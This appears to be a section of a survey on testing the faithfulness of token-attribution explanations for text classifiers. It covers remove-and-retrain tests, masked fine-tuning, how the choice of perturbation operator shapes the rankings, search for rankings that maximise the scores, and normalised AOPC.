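RACU stands for relative area between curves. It is 0% for a ranking that performs the same as random and negative for one that performs worse. It would be 100% for a ranking that immediately brought performance down to the fully masked level.

On the film-review sentences of SST-2, RACU was 40% for gradients, 45% for integrated gradients and 55% for leave-one-out with tokens ranked by the absolute size of their attributions. With signed attributions, integrated gradients reached 106% and leave-one-out 171%. A signed ranking can exceed 100% because it first removes the words that support the correct class and leaves the opposing words in place, so the model predicts the wrong class. The gradient multiplied by the input scored −12% with signed attributions, worse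 than random masking.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that methods that mask tokens, such as leave-one-out, are the most faithful for these models. Part of leave-one-out's lead must come from its similarity to the test, since after every step it identifies the tokens whose masking would hurt the model most, and the tester then masks them. Madsen and colleagues did not score the same explanations on ordinarily fine-tuned models, because they consider the score invalid there. They therefore have no direct evidence for their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful.

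Masked fine-tuning also makes the drop depend partly on how easy the removed word is to guess from the rest of the review, as marginalising does. The model learns to predict the label from whichever words remain, so without "hilarious" its output approaches an average over the words that could have stood there.

A company that deploys a classifier trained on inputs with missing words can test explanations of the model its customers use, one text at a time. If a classifier already in service wasn't trained this way, the company would have to replace it first. The scores would then apply only to the replacement, which may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate.

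*F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the out-of-distribution problem, and reports that it assesses explanation quality better than earlier scores on several types of data.

### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues introduced the retraining test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute attributions for every training and test example.
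2. In every example, replace the highest-ranked share of the features, such as 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples, then repeat the procedure for larger shares and for a random ranking.

The new classifier is trained on inputs that had features removed in the same way as the test inputs. If it is less accurate than one trained after random removal, the features identified by the explanation carry information about the class.

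The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, removing or keeping five different shares of the pixels. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

Networks retrained on photographs with a random 90% of their pixels removed reached 63.53% accuracy, which served as the baseline. Accuracy was 66.75% when the removed pixels were selected using gradients and 68.20% when they were selected using integrated gradients. Both methods were therefore worse than random selection at identifying important pixels, although they had seemed to work in a test without retraining. Removing the pixels selected by VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, lowered accuracy to 10.41%.

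Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that such a large drop requires no knowledge of the model. They removed 90% of each photograph in a dataset of birds, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. New networks trained on these photographs were 62% accurate with scattered pixels missing and 5% accurate with the rectangle missing. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so scattered gaps hide much less of the picture's content. VarGrad may have benefited from this, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it seemed to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

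Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of a range of methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They used only images, but tests on text may have a similar problem. Masking a whole clause could remove more information than masking the same number of scattered words, because a reader or a model can often guess scattered words from their neighbours.

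### Redundant words and recursive ROAR

A drop in accuracy after retraining is easier to interpret than no drop. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy can stay high either because the ranking is bad or because other features carry the same information.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." to show how retraining can mislead a tester. Suppose the classifier relies on "great" and the explanation correctly ranks it first. The tester masks "great" and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the explanation looks useless even though it is correct.

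Their solution is recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of training:

1. Train a classifier and compute its attributions for all the data.
2. Mask the highest-ranked 10% of the tokens in every text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and compute *its* attributions.
4. Mask the next 10% according to the new attributions, keep the earlier masks, and return to step 3 until every token is masked.

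In the example, the second classifier's attributions should rank "liked" near the top, so the tester masks it in the next round. Hooker and colleagues had suggested recomputing attributions for models that ignore some of their inputs, but thought it unnecessary for deep networks. Results on the Diabetes dataset, whose health records average more than 2,000 tokens and repeat much of their content, suggest that deep networks need it too. Gradient rankings of these records did not appear faithful under plain ROAR, but under recursive ROAR they had a RACU of 57% for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence, and 58% for RoBERTa.

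Masking tokens in steps of 10% still misses some redundancy, because the tester masks many tokens before recomputing anything. On bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions, RoBERTa's performance fell to 65% after a single step that masked the roughly 30 tokens ranked most important by gradients. When Madsen, Meade and colleagues masked one token at a time and retrained the model after each, performance fell to 30% after ten tokens.

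They also tried both versions of ROAR on the artificial dataset of Hooker and colleagues, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Only recursive ROAR matched the ideal curve. But that curve reflects which features are informative in the data, not which ones the model uses, so the match doesn't show that recursive ROAR measures faithfulness.

The main experiment covered eight datasets, with five training runs for each condition. The table gives RACU in percent for five of the datasets. There are no attention scores for RoBERTa because it has many layers of attention and there is no standard way to turn them into one score per token.

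| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every dataset and model. Integrated gradients did well on film reviews with both models, but on SNLI they were worse than random for the LSTM and the better of the two methods for RoBERTa. Attention weights, which earlier studies had judged unfaithful, gave some of the best rankings for the LSTM on most datasets. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that users have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model instead of relying on a general recommendation. The figures for bAbI-3 with RoBERTa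 are the least certain, with an interval for integrated gradients from about −77 to −10.

Retraining can introduce new evidence. Most ROAR (remove and retrain) tests compute attributions for the true class of each text. If an explanation ranks "bad" first in negative reviews but not in positive ones, masking the top-ranked word removes "bad" only from the negative reviews. The new classifier then sees "bad" only in positive reviews and can learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes a similar problem with images, where the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network additional cues.

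This leakage probably explains why RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is. But it could still change how two methods rank if one leaks more than the other.

### Which model a retraining score describes

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), which used both AOPC and ROAR on images, says that AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR uses a series of retrained models and is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

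Song and colleagues prove that attributions can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. In their example, an input has two independent binary features, and the label always equals the first. An attribution method ranks one feature or the other highest, depending on the model it is explaining. When it ranks the second highest, the tester removes that feature, and a new model can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A fixed rule that always ranks the first feature highest contains no information about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score because the tester then always removes the feature that determines the label.

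The same thing could happen with text. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", although the messages also contain many religious words. An explanation that ranks "Posting" first is faithful, but a classifier retrained without that word can still do well. Removing the religious words, which an unfaithful explanation might rank first, could lower the retrained classifier's accuracy more. A ROAR score is therefore poor evidence when a model relies on something unexpected, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

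Recursion doesn't solve this problem, because every attribution after the first round comes from a retrained model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues say that recursive ROAR evaluates a model *architecture* on a task, and that the spread across training runs indicates what to expect from any one model. This can help a developer choose an attribution method before training a classifier. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their formal account of faithfulness tests because it changes the model, whereas the tests they cover observe how a fixed model responds to different inputs.

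Retraining can't assess a single explanation either. Masking one review among thousands leaves the new classifier almost unchanged, so a tester has to mask them all and can judge the explanations only as a set. A user therefore can't use ROAR to find out whether to trust the highlighting in the Steve Martin review.

An attribution method's score can also differ between prepared and retrained models. The table compares the two models' RACU for RoBERTa, with tokens ranked by the absolute size of their attributions in the prepared model.

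| Attribution method | SST-2, prepared | SST-2, recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, prepared | bAbI-2, recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input times gradient | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |

The order is the same on SST-2. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients rank last under recursive ROAR but score about the same as plain gradients on the prepared model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that the prepared model gets higher scores because its test has no leakage from retraining, and because gradients behave better in a model that is robust to missing words. The comparison can't separate these two possible causes, because the underlying models also differ.

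### Requiring changes that the model was trained for

In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, whose authors include Madsen, made the idea behind masked fine-tuning a general requirement. Its definition of faithfulness requires *validity*, meaning that training prepared the model for the tester's changes, and *agreement* between the attributions and the effects of those changes.

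Training a classifier on inputs with mask tokens prepares it for a test that masks words, but not necessarily for one that deletes words or sets their embeddings to zero. A tester would therefore have to report which of these changes the training included.

The proposal also moves the preparation from fine-tuning to pretraining. Its language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore tokens hidden at rates from 0% to 100%, so its training includes missing words from the start. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that the preparation need not severely harm a large model's performance, but Steerling-8B also has other interpretability features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

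Even if training on millions of masked texts makes masked inputs valid for a model, its token scores can still disagree with the perturbation curve. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* scores tokens by leave-one-out, replacing each with a mask. These scores are exact for masking one token, but a perturbation curve requires masking many together. For redundant words such as "funniest" and "hilarious", the two scores add up to almost zero, so they predict almost no change when a tester masks both words. The actual drop could be large.

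## Experiments that change the perturbation or search for the highest score

A leave-one-out attribution predicts exactly what happens when a tester removes one token, because it is computed by removing that token. Ju and colleagues regard this as a flaw in deletion tests, arguing that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so a good score shows only that two attribution methods agree.

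The argument holds exactly when the test removes a single word. The drop after removing the top-ranked word is that word's leave-one-out attribution, and leave-one-out ranks the word with the largest drop first, so no other ranking can score higher. The same reasoning applies to other perturbation operators. If the tester replaces a word with likely substitutes instead of deleting it, marginalising gives the best single choice because it scores each word by the same substitution. Ju and colleagues add that nobody can show that any one operator is the faithful one, so researchers can favour a method by choosing the operator.

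Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with a test of completeness, the requirement that a text's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. A method designed to satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients, passes this test trivially.

The comparison is limited because leave-one-out directly measures the drop after deleting a word. A ranking that agrees with leave-one-out about single deletions is therefore right about them. The disagreement is over whether the effect of a deletion is a good measure of how much the model used the word in the intact text.

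Leave-one-out also loses its guarantee as soon as the tester removes a second word. In an invented example, a tester deletes three words from the Steve Martin review and records these drops in the probability of "positive":

| Words deleted | Drop |
|---|---|
| "best" | 0.10 |
| "funniest" | 0.02 |
| "hilarious" | 0.01 |
| "best" and "funniest" | 0.13 |
| "best" and "hilarious" | 0.12 |
| "funniest" and "hilarious" | 0.50 |
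| All three | 0.60 |

Leave-one-out ranks "best" first, then "funniest", then "hilarious". Deleting the words in this order gives drops of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.60, for an AOPC of 0.21. Deleting "funniest", then "hilarious", then "best" gives drops of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60, for an AOPC of 0.28.

### Choosing the operator to choose the winner

Ju and colleagues tested their objection on a BERT classifier that labelled 86.4% of the SST-2 film-review sentences correctly. They compared three attribution methods that remove words in different ways:

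- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg is the marginalising procedure, which substitutes likely words.
- HEDGE repeatedly splits the sentence where the parts interact least. It scores each resulting span by replacing all the *other* words with padding tokens and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

They altered 20% of the words in each sentence. Their AOPC is the average drop at that single cut-off, and their AUC is the area under the probability curve. The table gives the results for deletion, substitution and padding. A higher AOPC is better for all three operators, while a lower AUC is better for deletion and substitution and a higher AUC is better for padding.

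| Method | AOPC, deletion | AUC, deletion | AOPC, substitution | AUC, substitution | AOPC, padding | AUC, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | 0.978 | 0.984 |

Under both AOPC and AUC, leave-one-out performs best when the tester deletes words, and Marg performs best when the tester replaces them with likely ones. The choice of perturbation therefore determines the winner. Earlier, the paper that introduced HEDGE used AOPC with deletion, and the paper that introduced Marg used AUC with substitution. A reader comparing the two papers could easily have missed that their tests favoured different methods.

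The padding result is harder to interpret because the test changed both the operator and the choice of words to replace. Ju and colleagues designed it to suit HEDGE, which had come last on the other four scores. It replaces the *unimportant* words and leaves the important ones in place, which makes it more like a sufficiency test. A good explanation should then keep the model confident, which is presumably why the values are close to 1 and higher is better. HEDGE may have won because of either change, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

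*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, provides the missing comparison by padding the *top-ranked* words. It tested a new method against several existing ones on SST-2 and on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs like SNLI, altering 10% or 20% of the words by padding and by deletion. With padding, HEDGE beat leave-one-out in three of the four comparisons, and by 2.9 percentage points on average across all four. With deletion, it again won three of the four, and its average lead was 1.5 points. Padding may help HEDGE a little, but leave-one-out did not come out ahead with deletion, although it had in the first experiment.

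The short sentences in the first experiment also favoured leave-one-out under deletion. Sentences in this kind of data average about 19 words, so deleting 20% of the words removes about three, which is close to the one-word case, where no method can beat leave-one-out. The experiment used a single classifier and reported no margins of error, and Marg's lead over leave-one-out in AOPC with substitution was only 0.013. The results are good evidence that one operator cannot settle a close comparison between two methods that each resemble a different operator, but weaker evidence that *every* result depends on the operator, since HEDGE scored worse than both other methods whenever the tester removed the top-ranked words.

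### Searching for the best ranking

Zhou and Shah draw a different conclusion from the same observation. They ask why one shouldn't search for the explanation with the highest score if the score really measures an explanation's quality.

Leave-one-out already gives the best possible result on two scores, so neither needs a search. The first is the rank correlation between a text's attributions and the drops from removing each token alone. Leave-one-out attributions are those drops, so the correlation is 1 by definition. The second is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the tester removes the top-ranked token. With two classes, if removing at least one of the tokens on its own changes the class, removing the token with the largest drop also changes it.

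The second proof is less secure with three or more classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one token changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, while removing only a second token instead changes them to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22. Leave-one-out ranks the first token higher because removing it lowers the predicted class's probability more, but only removing the second token changes the prediction.

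Zhou and Shah acknowledge that scores based on single removals are too restrictive, because they miss words that duplicate one another. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem by also removing or keeping several words together, but the best ranking is harder to find because even a 19-word sentence has about 10^17 possible orders.

Two properties make the search manageable. The scores depend only on the order of the tokens, and they are sums in which each term depends only on the tokens ranked so far. Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. If S is the set of top-ranked tokens at one step, that step contributes

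p(S alone) − p(text without S)

to the sum, before division by L + 1. A search can therefore score the beginning of a ranking before deciding the rest. Zhou and Shah use beam search:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every partial ranking in the beam by each token that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Add up the contributions so far and keep only the best B extended rankings, where B is the beam size.
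4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings contain every token, then choose the best.

The three-word example shows why the search keeps more than one partial ranking. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it maximises AOPC alone. With a beam size of one, it picks "best" because that word has the largest single drop, so it never tries removing "funniest" and "hilarious" first. It ends with an AOPC of 0.21, the same as leave-one-out. With a beam size of two, it also keeps "funniest". At the next step, "funniest" followed by "hilarious" has a total drop of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for "best" followed by "funniest", and the search then finds the order with an AOPC of 0.28.

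The result is a ranking of words without signs or sizes. Zhou and Shah shift the ranks by a constant so that as many as possible have the same sign as the leave-one-out attributions. The shift marks some words as evidence against the prediction without changing the ranking.

The experiment tested the search with a beam size of 100 on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, deleting words from film-review sentences. The last column of the table gives the share of sentences whose predicted class changed when the top-ranked word was deleted.

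| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Switching point | Class changed by top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

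Beam search has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as expected, since it optimises them. It also has the best switching point, which it did not optimise directly.

The search was fast on these short sentences. With a beam size of one, it took 0.38 seconds per explanation and reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. LIME took 4.75 seconds and scored lower. Increasing the beam size to 100 raised the time to 4.37 seconds and comprehensiveness to 0.740. The small gain suggests that 0.740 is close to the maximum but doesn't prove it.

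Long texts are a bigger problem, because the number of token sets to score grows with the square of the length. With a beam size of one, the search scores 190 sets for a 19-word sentence and 500,500 for a 1,000-word review, and each set takes two model runs. Zhou and Shah's software can rank whole sentences instead of words, which requires fewer model runs but gives a coarser explanation.

### Searching for sets instead of rankings

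Hase and colleagues had already searched for explanations that score well on longer texts. They looked for the best *set* of tokens at each cut-off, using a method that they call parallel local search. It runs ten separate searches, each of which works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of tokens of the required size and compute its score.
2. Propose a similar set that the search has not yet tried.
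3. Move to the new set only if its score is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out, then report the best set.

Hase and colleagues gave every attribution method the same amount of compute as their random search. The table shows sufficiency in percentage points (lower is better) for ordinary BERT models and for models trained on inputs with missing words.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | Random search, ordinary | Parallel local search, ordinary | LIME, prepared | Random search, prepared | Parallel local search, prepared |
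|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 |

Random search outperformed LIME in nine of the ten comparisons, although it uses no theory of what makes a word important. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.07 points on MultiRC with the prepared models, but the margin on SNLI with the ordinary models was more than 21 points. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in every comparison and the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten. On BoolQ with the ordinary models, its comprehensiveness was 72.78, which was 17 points higher than random search's.

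The comparison gives the search methods more freedom than LIME. They can choose one set of tokens when the tester keeps 5% of the text, an unrelated set when the tester keeps 10%, and different sets again for comprehensiveness. LIME must use a single ranking for all of these tests, which may explain part of its deficit. A user who wants one highlighted text would face the same constraint.

Most of the sufficiency values are negative, which means that the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. On Evidence Inference, the sets found by parallel local search raised the ordinary models' confidence by about 21 points on average, much as the single word "did" had done in the Tesla question of Feng and colleagues. The scores reward such sets, but users may not want them. They show what could make the model confident, but the model may not have relied on them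 when it had the whole text.

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues developed after LIME, looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction while the rest of the text varies. It did worse than random search on sufficiency in all ten comparisons. A user might still prefer an Anchors explanation, because sufficiency gives a set of words full credit for preserving the prediction in a single altered text.

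### Does the search exploit the score?

Zhou and Shah discuss the danger that a search might find a ranking that scores highly without describing the model well. They relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They looked for evidence of the problem in several ways.

They first scored the beam-search rankings on measures that the search had not optimised. The rankings had the best switching point, but this is weak evidence, because the switching point comes from the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness. LIME did better on both scores based on single deletions. Its top word changed the class slightly more often (25.5% against 25.0%), and its attributions correlated more strongly with the single-deletion drops (0.527 against 0.438).

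One of the other scores turned out to be faulty. It measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are added from least to most important. Random rankings did best on it, with a correlation of 0.599, compared with 0.423 for beam search and 0.342 for LIME. Zhou and Shah explain that a good ranking puts words that count against the prediction last, so the tester adds them first and confidence falls before it rises. A variant that ignores words with negative attributions is even easier to exploit. An attribution method can lower all its values until only the top word has a non-negative one, and it will get a perfect score if removing that word reduces the model's confidence at all.

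Zhou and Shah's main test for overfitting adds noise to the rankings. A word might have a large effect in one partial sentence and almost none in others. LIME and SHAP average over many partial sentences, but a search could rank such a word highly because of that one partial sentence. If the search relied on many such coincidences, slightly reordering the words should sharply lower its score.

Zhou and Shah therefore added a random number to each word's rank, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of up to 4 positions. As the noise increased, the beam-search ranking's comprehensiveness and switching-point scores worsened slightly faster than those of the other rankings, but it remained the best on both even with the most noise. They conclude that any overfitting was slight.

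This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on a few fragile combinations. But a ranking can also exploit the model in a way that still works after small reorderings. For example, if a RoBERTa model predicts "negative" for almost any text without a verb, a search could rank verbs high in positive reviews. Moving a verb up or down a few places would not remove that advantage.

They also compared the attributions with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search had the second-highest correlation, after LIME. This check assumes that the classifier mainly uses words that people consider emotional. That is reasonable for film reviews, but Ju and colleagues reject this kind of assumption. The check also measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

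The SNLI results of Hase and colleagues are stronger evidence of a problem. With the best sets of words that random search found, ordinary models lost no confidence, but models trained on inputs with missing words lost about 15 points. The gap suggests that a search can exploit unfamiliar inputs, although the two kinds of model may also rely on different words.

Zhou and Shah searched an ordinary RoBERTa model using plain deletion, so their search could also have exploited quirks in how the model handles deleted text. They treat the choice of operator as a separate question. A more demanding check would search with one operator and score the ranking with another. If a ranking found by deletion kept its lead when the tester used mask tokens, that lead would be less likely to depend on quirks of deleted text.

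### Rejecting the ranking or using the maximiser

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods. Zhou and Shah conclude that someone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME over the ranking that maximises them. Both groups agree that a score implicitly defines its own best explanation, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to distrust the score or to use the explanation.

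Zhou and Shah generalise the point into what they call a duality between definitions and evaluations. A tester can turn any attribution method into a test by scoring other explanations on their distance from that method's explanations. Gradients and LIME would each get the best score on a test based on their own explanations, but few people would accept that as evidence of quality. A deletion test provides better evidence because it records how the model behaves, though only on texts with missing words.

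Sharing an operator with the test does not guarantee the best score, which weakens the case for rejecting the rankings. In the neural network that Nguyen trained on newsgroup messages, gradient saliency had a better switching point than leave-one-out (22% against 27%, p < 0.001), even though leave-one-out deletes words, as the test does, and gradient saliency does not. Leave-one-out probably lost its advantage as more words were deleted because, as Nguyen notes, it estimates each word's contribution independently.

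Zhou and Shah's results support the same conclusion. Leave-one-out deletes words, as their test does, yet it ranked below LIME, SHAP and even integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, so they are more like a test that deletes the whole sentence than leave-one-out is. A looser form of the objection may therefore still apply to LIME and SHAP.

Even this broader resemblance doesn't always help. Basu and Chakraborty scored explanations of BERT by how much of the prediction remained when they kept only the top 20% of tokens (higher is better). LIME came first on the short SST-2 sentences, with 0.617 against 0.394 for gradients. On the long IMDB reviews, it scored only 0.182, while gradients scored 0.519. This may be because LIME has to estimate many more word effects in a long review. Nguyen's results show that its rankings get worse when it has too few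 samples.

These counterexamples support a narrower rule than Ju and colleagues propose. A deletion score is poor evidence that leave-one-out is better than Marg, especially if the tester removes only a few words. It is more informative when a method wins despite not resembling the operator, as saliency did in Nguyen's network, or when the methods' ranking stays the same under several operators.

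The argument for using the maximiser also depends on the question being asked. A beam-search ranking is a good answer if the question is which order of deletions lowers the model's confidence fastest while the top words alone keep it high. A higher score does not show that the ranking best explains how the model processed the intact text, because the original question was whether deletion scores measure that. Hase and colleagues take an intermediate position, recommending parallel local search but for models trained on inputs with missing words.

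The underlying difficulty, according to Zhou and Shah, is that an attribution method can compute its own score in advance, using the same model runs that the tester will use to grade it. A classifier cannot do this when its accuracy is tested, because it has no access to the correct labels. Zhou and Shah therefore also used a test with planted words, whose locations they hid from the attribution methods, and advocated measuring whether explanations help people with practical tasks.

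### Safeguards in recent studies

The simplest safeguard is to report results from more than one perturbation operator. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two, comparing each explanation with random selections, and treating disagreement between operators as uncertainty about the explanation. In 18 of their 56 deletion tests on English texts, the explanations did worse than random selections. Most of these were gradient explanations that gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

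Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether agreement between operators is a reliable sign. In four examples where gradients had selected words such as "a" instead of "gorgeous", both operators gave a win rate of 0%. In cases that they describe as genuinely faithful, both gave win rates above 77%. The four bad examples are useful, though few, but the faithful cases are less convincing because their high win rates seem to be the reason for calling them faithful.

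A second operator is most useful if it removes words differently from the competing attribution methods. When a method and the test share an operator, researchers should say so. They should also choose the operators before they see which method scores best, or at least by a criterion that does not involve the explanations. When they introduce a method that searches for a high score, they can compare it with a random search that uses the same number of model runs, as Hase and colleagues did. Without that comparison, a good score may reflect only the number of attempts.

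Ju and colleagues kept using AOPC after criticising it. In their study of hierarchical explanations, they rank methods by AOPC but report results for both deletion and padding, and they note that different operators can give different results. They also say that they did not customise the operator to suit their method, since it uses existing ways of computing attributions. Their method had the highest score in seven of the eight comparisons, so the choice between these two operators is unlikely to explain its lead.

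Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, explain a classifier by replacing short stretches of a voltage signal with zeros. One of their scores is the rank correlation between each stretch's attribution and the drop from replacing that stretch alone. They warn that this score, which is close to the correlation that leave-one-out maximises in Zhou and Shah's proof, may favour methods based on occlusion. They also report deletion and insertion curves, and clearly state that these use the same operator, replacement with zeros.

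Other recent studies adopt only some of the safeguards. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) computes its deletion scores with a single operator, which hides up to 20% of the tokens from attention. Saifullah and colleagues used their preliminary test on random replacements to choose one operator. Choosing it this way makes it harder to favour a particular method, but doesn't show whether another operator would change how the methods rank. Poolpol and colleagues reported results for all four of their operators.

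Some researchers have instead stopped relying on such scores. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, repeat the circularity objection in a study of chest X-rays, and note that the developers of the explanation benchmark M4 had acknowledged the resemblance between LIME and their own perturbation test. Manna and Sett train two versions of a classifier, one with privacy protection and one without, and measure how similar their explanations are. They leave it to physicians to judge whether an explanation is suitable. The similarity score doesn't require choosing a perturbation operator for the test, but two similar explanations can both be wrong.

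## Mathematical analysis of what the scores can compare

A perfect explanation of one model can have a lower AOPC than a perfect explanation of another, even if everyone accepts the perturbation operator. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

model A = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

model B = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

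Both models output 1.0 when all four features are present. Removing a feature subtracts exactly its weight, so the weights are the correct attributions. The correct order of removal is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ for model A and x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ for model B. Edin and colleagues divide the sum of the drops by the number of steps, which gives these comprehensiveness scores:

model A: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

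model B: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Model B scores higher because most of its output comes from a single feature, not because its explanation is better. It also has the better sufficiency, 0.35 against 0.50. (Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked features first, so lower is better.)

The switching point has the same bias. If the predicted class changes when the output falls below 0.5, model A changes class after two removals and model B after one, so their switching points are 0.5 and 0.25. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be good in a model, but argue researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness.

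### How interactions limit the scores

Edin and colleagues built two more models in which the features interact:

OR model = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the OR model, x₁ and x₂ duplicate each other, like "funniest" and "hilarious" in the Steve Martin review. In the AND model, neither counts without the other, much as "not" and "bad" are praise only together.

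Four features can be removed in 24 orders, so one can try them all. For each model, the table shows an order that gives the highest AOPC and one that gives the lowest.

| Model | Order of removal | Drop after 1 | Drop after 2 | Drop after 3 | Drop after 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.600 |
| OR, lowest | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
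| AND, highest | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| AND, lowest | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.650 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the OR model. Someone who compared the two models by this score would therefore conclude that the AND model's explanations are more faithful, whichever explanations they used. If they used sufficiency instead, they would always conclude that the OR model's explanations are more faithful.

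### Rescaling by the attainable range

Edin and colleagues propose a normalised score, NAOPC, which states where a ranking falls between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could reach for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For model A, the limits are 0.50 and 0.75, so the correct ranking scores (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 1, as it does for model B. A perfect sufficiency score becomes 0 for both models.

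The paper's equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead of the lower one, and the mistake remains in the version that Edin and colleagues published in 2025. Scores computed with this equation would all be too low by exactly 1. The paper's algorithm subtracts the correct limit.

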